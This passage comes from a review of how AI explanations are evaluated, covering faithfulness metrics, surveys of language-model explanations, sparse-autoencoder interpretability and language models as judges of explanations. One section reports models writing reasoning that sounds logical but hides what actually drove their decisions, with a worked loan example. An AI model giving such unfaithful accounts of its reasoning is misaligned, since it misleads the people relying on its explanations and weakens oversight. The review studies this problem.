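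The other measures of understanding did not always agree with how accurately people predicted the AI. Some people predicted it accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, and in practice users seldom know whether the explanations they see are fully correct.

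This is the best evidence so far that an explanation's correctness affects understanding. But Baer and colleagues built the AI, so they knew how correct the explanations were. A deletion score for a real network only estimates correctness, so its link with understanding is probably weaker.

The evidence on counterfactual explanations comes from people's opinions of them. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven computed measures, including the number of features changed, the size of the change, and how closely the changed case resembled real ones. The correlations were generally weak and differed between the three topics. Combining measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

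Liedeker and colleagues see this as a sign of structural limitations in the measures. But all their counterfactuals came from one method, so they may have been too similar to reveal what people care about. The study also had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. This makes it stronger evidence against a close match than against a modest one. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a measure with only a weak correlation would be of little practical use anyway. But even a strong correlation would have shown only that the measure predicts what people like, and people in the pension experiment were just as satisfied with useless explanations.

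The meta-analyses cannot fill this gap. Haag wanted to consider other influences on performance, including the validity of the explanations, but most studies did not report the necessary information or were too alike. If researchers published computed scores alongside their experimental results, a future meta-analysis could test whether more faithful explanations lead to better decisions.

Nobody has yet shown that any computed measure reliably predicts how well people will understand a model or make decisions with its help. A very low correctness score is a good reason to reject an explanation, since badly wrong explanations mislead people. But a developer who raises the score from 0.85 to 0.90 has no evidence that users will notice a difference.

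## Do surveys of language-model explanations treat evaluation differently?

Recent surveys of language-model explanations devote more space to evaluation than most older general surveys did, and they put much more emphasis on faithfulness. But they still report very few experiments with people. Most of the human judgement they describe comes from annotators who marked up texts in advance or from readers who rated explanations.

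### How the categories change

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by type of transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole passage at once, for example to classify it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate text one piece at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 process a passage and then generate text. The survey's main table lists eight methods for each type, although the best-known chatbots are decoder-only. The table keeps the old distinction between local and global explanations. Alongside "post hoc" it adds "prompt time", for explanations that users get by asking the model to explain itself or show its steps. The table has no column for how anyone tested a method.

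Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, separate local explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Their local explanations include feature attribution, explanations that the model writes itself, chain of thought (in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step), and documents that the system retrieves to support its answer. Retrieved documents are an odd fit, because a document can show that an answer is true without showing why the model gave it.

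### Annotators instead of participants

Palikhe and colleagues divide evaluation into plausibility and faithfulness, and describe ERASER, a set of tests for both. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters, and the model highlights words to explain a refusal. To measure plausibility, a researcher compares these words with the ones an annotator marked in advance. If the annotator marked six words and the model five, with four in common, the overlap is 4 / (6 + 5 − 4) = 0.57, which counts as a match because it is above 0.5.

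One faithfulness test deletes all the highlighted words at once. If the probability of "refuse" falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, the model hardly used those words, even though the annotator highlighted the same ones. It may have relied on the applicant's address instead.

Nobody in this procedure reads an explanation and then uses it. The survey does mention one comparison by users, of LIME and TransSHAP, a version of SHAP for transformers. They slightly preferred LIME overall, but preferred TransSHAP on some details of the display. In the abstract of a shorter version of *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) promised to examine evaluation, but that version has no section on it.

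*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that comparing highlights doesn't work for explanations in ordinary language, because they have no single correct wording. It mentions a better test, a version of forward simulation, in which someone who reads "refused because of a missed payment" should be able to predict the decision for the same applicant without the missed payment. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, found that most studies instead ask people for ratings or measure how closely the text resembles a human explanation. It recommends accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous, which would make the comparison fairer but would still measure only plausibility.

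In a section on human evaluation, Atakishiyev and colleagues advise researchers to consider how many evaluators they need, how expert the evaluators should be and what criteria they should use, but report no results from human evaluations. They also list nine automatic evaluation tools, several of which measure how well a model answers rather than how well it explains. AGIEval, for example, tests models on standardised exams.

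Their own experiments had no participants either, although they present the results as showing what explanations mean for recipients' trust. In one experiment, they showed a model four driving scenes and asked it follow-up questions, such as what would happen if something in the scene were different. The model answered correctly for three scenes. They argue that an explanation is faithful if the model can also answer such questions. This criterion is too weak, because a model can understand a scene well and still misreport how it reached its first answer.

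### When the model writes its own explanation

LIME and SHAP are procedures outside the model, so a researcher can examine how they produce a score. When a language model explains itself, the explanation comes from the system being examined, which was trained to produce plausible text. In an example from Atakishiyev and colleagues, a model solves a problem about apples by writing "10 − 3 + 5 = 12", which is correct, but it may have recognised a familiar pattern instead of doing the subtraction and addition. Readers can check the arithmetic but not how the model got the answer, so they may rate an explanation highly because it is fluent.

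Timing also matters, because an explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. The model can then use that text when it produces the answer, but the answer may still depend on something else. Lyu and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by having a model write its reasoning in symbols, from which a conventional program calculated the answer. This guarantees that the symbols determine the answer, but not that they show why the model chose them.

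Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in 15 models, using realistic prompts. A survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues reports that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, sometimes wrote reasoning that sounded logical but did not match how they had reached their decisions. The survey gives no rate for this or for the similar findings it lists.

Researchers can estimate such a rate without participants. Suppose the bank takes 100 applications that its language model approved and adds the sentence "My manager expects a refusal." The model now refuses 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the manager in ten of those. The reasoning has therefore revealed the influence in at most 25% of the cases where it changed the decision. A person who read one of the other 30 explanations couldn't tell that anything was missing, because the omission is only visible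 when the two versions of the application are compared. The bank should also run the original applications again, since some answers may change by chance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that evaluates several kinds of explanation, concludes that an explanation's plausibility to people and its computed faithfulness need not improve together, and that researchers should measure both.

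Experiments with people can answer a different question, which is whether readers can find mistakes in written reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 participants ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the wrong step. Each saw one of four formats:

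| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | About 60 |
| Interactive lines of code | 82.5% | About 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so the advantage over plain text may not come from the graph or the code. The errors came from a dataset in which researchers had planted them, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained one. Participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas people who use a chatbot for homework may check its reasoning less carefully.

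The experiment measured how well people can check a solution, not whether the steps reflect the model's computation. Being able to check the solution is enough for a student, who mainly needs the steps to be right. The loan applicant needs to know why the model refused her, and a sensible explanation may not give the actual reason.

### Surveys of a network's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid relying on the model's account of itself. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two main approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for it in the network, or take the network apart and work out what each part does.

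Probing is the usual way to look for a concept in a neural network. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from the network's internal values. TCAV's concept vectors are one example of probing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Analysing the network's parts is harder because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate the list of internal values, h, as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. The autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero, and reconstructs h as b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction that represents one feature and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the use of many features.

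A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated text. If "urs" followed "D" earlier in a passage, one part of the circuit records this, and another makes "urs" more likely when "D" appears again.

Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of part of a network as a hypothesis to test. Researchers can check whether it predicts when the part becomes active, whether it explains the network's unusual failures, or whether a handmade replacement works as well. They can also test their methods on a small network whose workings they already know. The strictest test compares the method with the best alternative on a real task, and Sharkey and colleagues say few researchers do this without picking tasks that favour their method.

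They also report a large error in the autoencoders. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal values with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Like the bank's rule list, a readable imitation may leave out much of what the original does.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that an autoencoder has recovered the right features, that a feature's description is accurate, that the network uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. It also grades the evidence for different kinds of claim. A label based on a few selected examples is weak evidence that a description is accurate. Correct predictions on new examples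 are moderate evidence, and predictions that also distinguish the feature from similar ones are stronger. None of the grades requires human raters.

Their examples show why success on one claim is weak evidence for another. In one comparison of ways to make a model write in a chosen language, editing autoencoder features scored 42.3, while a simpler method that edited the internal values directly scored 84.5. In several other tests, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained networks and on networks with random parameters, so these scores fail the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for heatmaps.

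In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the broadest of these surveys, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe six research orientations, from seeking a complete account of a network to having models interpret themselves. They also propose a common five-dimension framework for evaluating claims about a network's internals. It takes up about eight of the survey's roughly 120 main pages.

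| Survey | How it sorts the work | How to evaluate an explanation | The role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palikhe and colleagues | By type of transformer | Overlap with annotators, and changes in the output | Annotators, and one comparison of users' preferences |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Local or mechanistic | Human and automatic evaluation, follow-up questions | Advice on choosing evaluators |
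| Sharkey and colleagues | By open problem | Predictions, interventions and practical tasks | Annotators who can be misled, and users of debugging tools |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | By the design, use and purpose of autoencoders | Graded evidence for each claim | None in the grades |
| Barez and colleagues | By method and research orientation | Framework with five dimensions | A short section on combining automated and human analysis |

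### Does research on internals need participants?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By this definition, a lay volunteer's opinion of a circuit is irrelevant. If researchers say that a feature represents French, they can strengthen it and see whether the model switches to French. Because the evidence is the network's response, an attractive explanation can fail the test.

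Human judgement can also mislead. A common way to interpret part of a network is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which annotators did this for directions in BERT's internal values and gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Other researchers found plausible interpretations even for directions chosen arbitrarily.

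Interventions can also mislead, and testing explanations on people would not solve this problem. To test a feature without introducing the autoencoder's reconstruction error, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend replacing h with h + D(z′ − z), where z′ contains the edited feature strengths. Even then, an edit may change the model's answer without identifying the mechanism the model normally relies on. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive in normal use.

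The case for testing explanations on people depends on what researchers claim. Experiments on a network can settle whether a circuit continues repeated text, but the claim that a feature has a human-understandable meaning is partly about people. Researchers increasingly have one language model write a description of a feature and another use it to predict when the feature will be active. Accurate predictions show that the description is informative to a language model, but a person might make worse predictions from it.

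Claims about safety also often depend on people. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of this research. Measuring false confidence requires comparing what a tool's users believe about a model with what the model does. Sharkey and colleagues cite one step in this direction, a tool that helped people debug a classifier in a toy task. In a larger study, researchers could plant faults in several models and count how many of the faults auditors find with the tool, with a simpler tool, and with neither tool.

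### Can a language model judge explanations instead?

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could rate explanations in place of people. They trained four kinds of model on synthetic and real data, and explained them with five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which produces counterfactuals. They gave GPT-5.4 each explanation with some background and told it to respond as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It scored the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness, producing 138,016 scores in total.

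For comparison, 48 people recruited online rated six explanations of one case, about whether a telecoms customer would leave. The main analysis used only the four text-only explanations. Each was scored on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average scores, with one score in each pair from people and the other from GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. Paired scores differed by 0.87 points on average.

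This figure says less than it seems to about choosing between explanations, because it combines different qualities. Suppose people and the judge both give high scores for clarity and low scores for actionability, but disagree about which of two explanations is better:

| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Clarity of B | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Actionability of A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Actionability of B | 2.5 | 3.0 |

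The rank correlation for these invented scores is 0.6, although the judge chose the wrong explanation both times. GPT-5.4's averages varied widely between qualities, from 2.9 for actionability to 5.7 for clarity, so these differences could account for much of the 0.69.

The correlations for single qualities are more relevant, but each is based on only four explanations. They ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of people's order. Even the perfect correlations are weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

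The faithfulness scores have a more basic problem, which is that GPT-5.4 never had access to the model being explained and so could not check whether an explanation was true. Its scores barely correlated (−0.13) with a version of the deletion test, although they did correlate with measures of stability. The prompt named the explanation method, and GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.2 points more faithful than LIME on average, so it may partly have been scoring the methods' reputations. It also gave higher faithfulness scores when the same explanation came with a plot, which may make feature scores easier to read but does not make them more accurate.

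Other language models did not always agree on how understandable the explanations were overall. The rank correlation was 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but −0.02 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. The result of an automated evaluation could therefore depend on which model a researcher picks as the judge.

The simulated users also need checking against real ones. GPT-5.4 rated explanations 1.8 points lower for simplicity when it answered as an end user than when it answered as a developer. This difference is plausible, but the comparison with people averaged over all four roles, so it does not show whether real end users and developers differ in this way.

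Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues want to use language models to screen many explanations and decide which ones to study with participants, not to replace participants. A model used this way should be able to predict which explanations help people perform a task. The study compared the model's ratings only with people's ratings, and in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people's satisfaction ratings did not predict which explanations helped.
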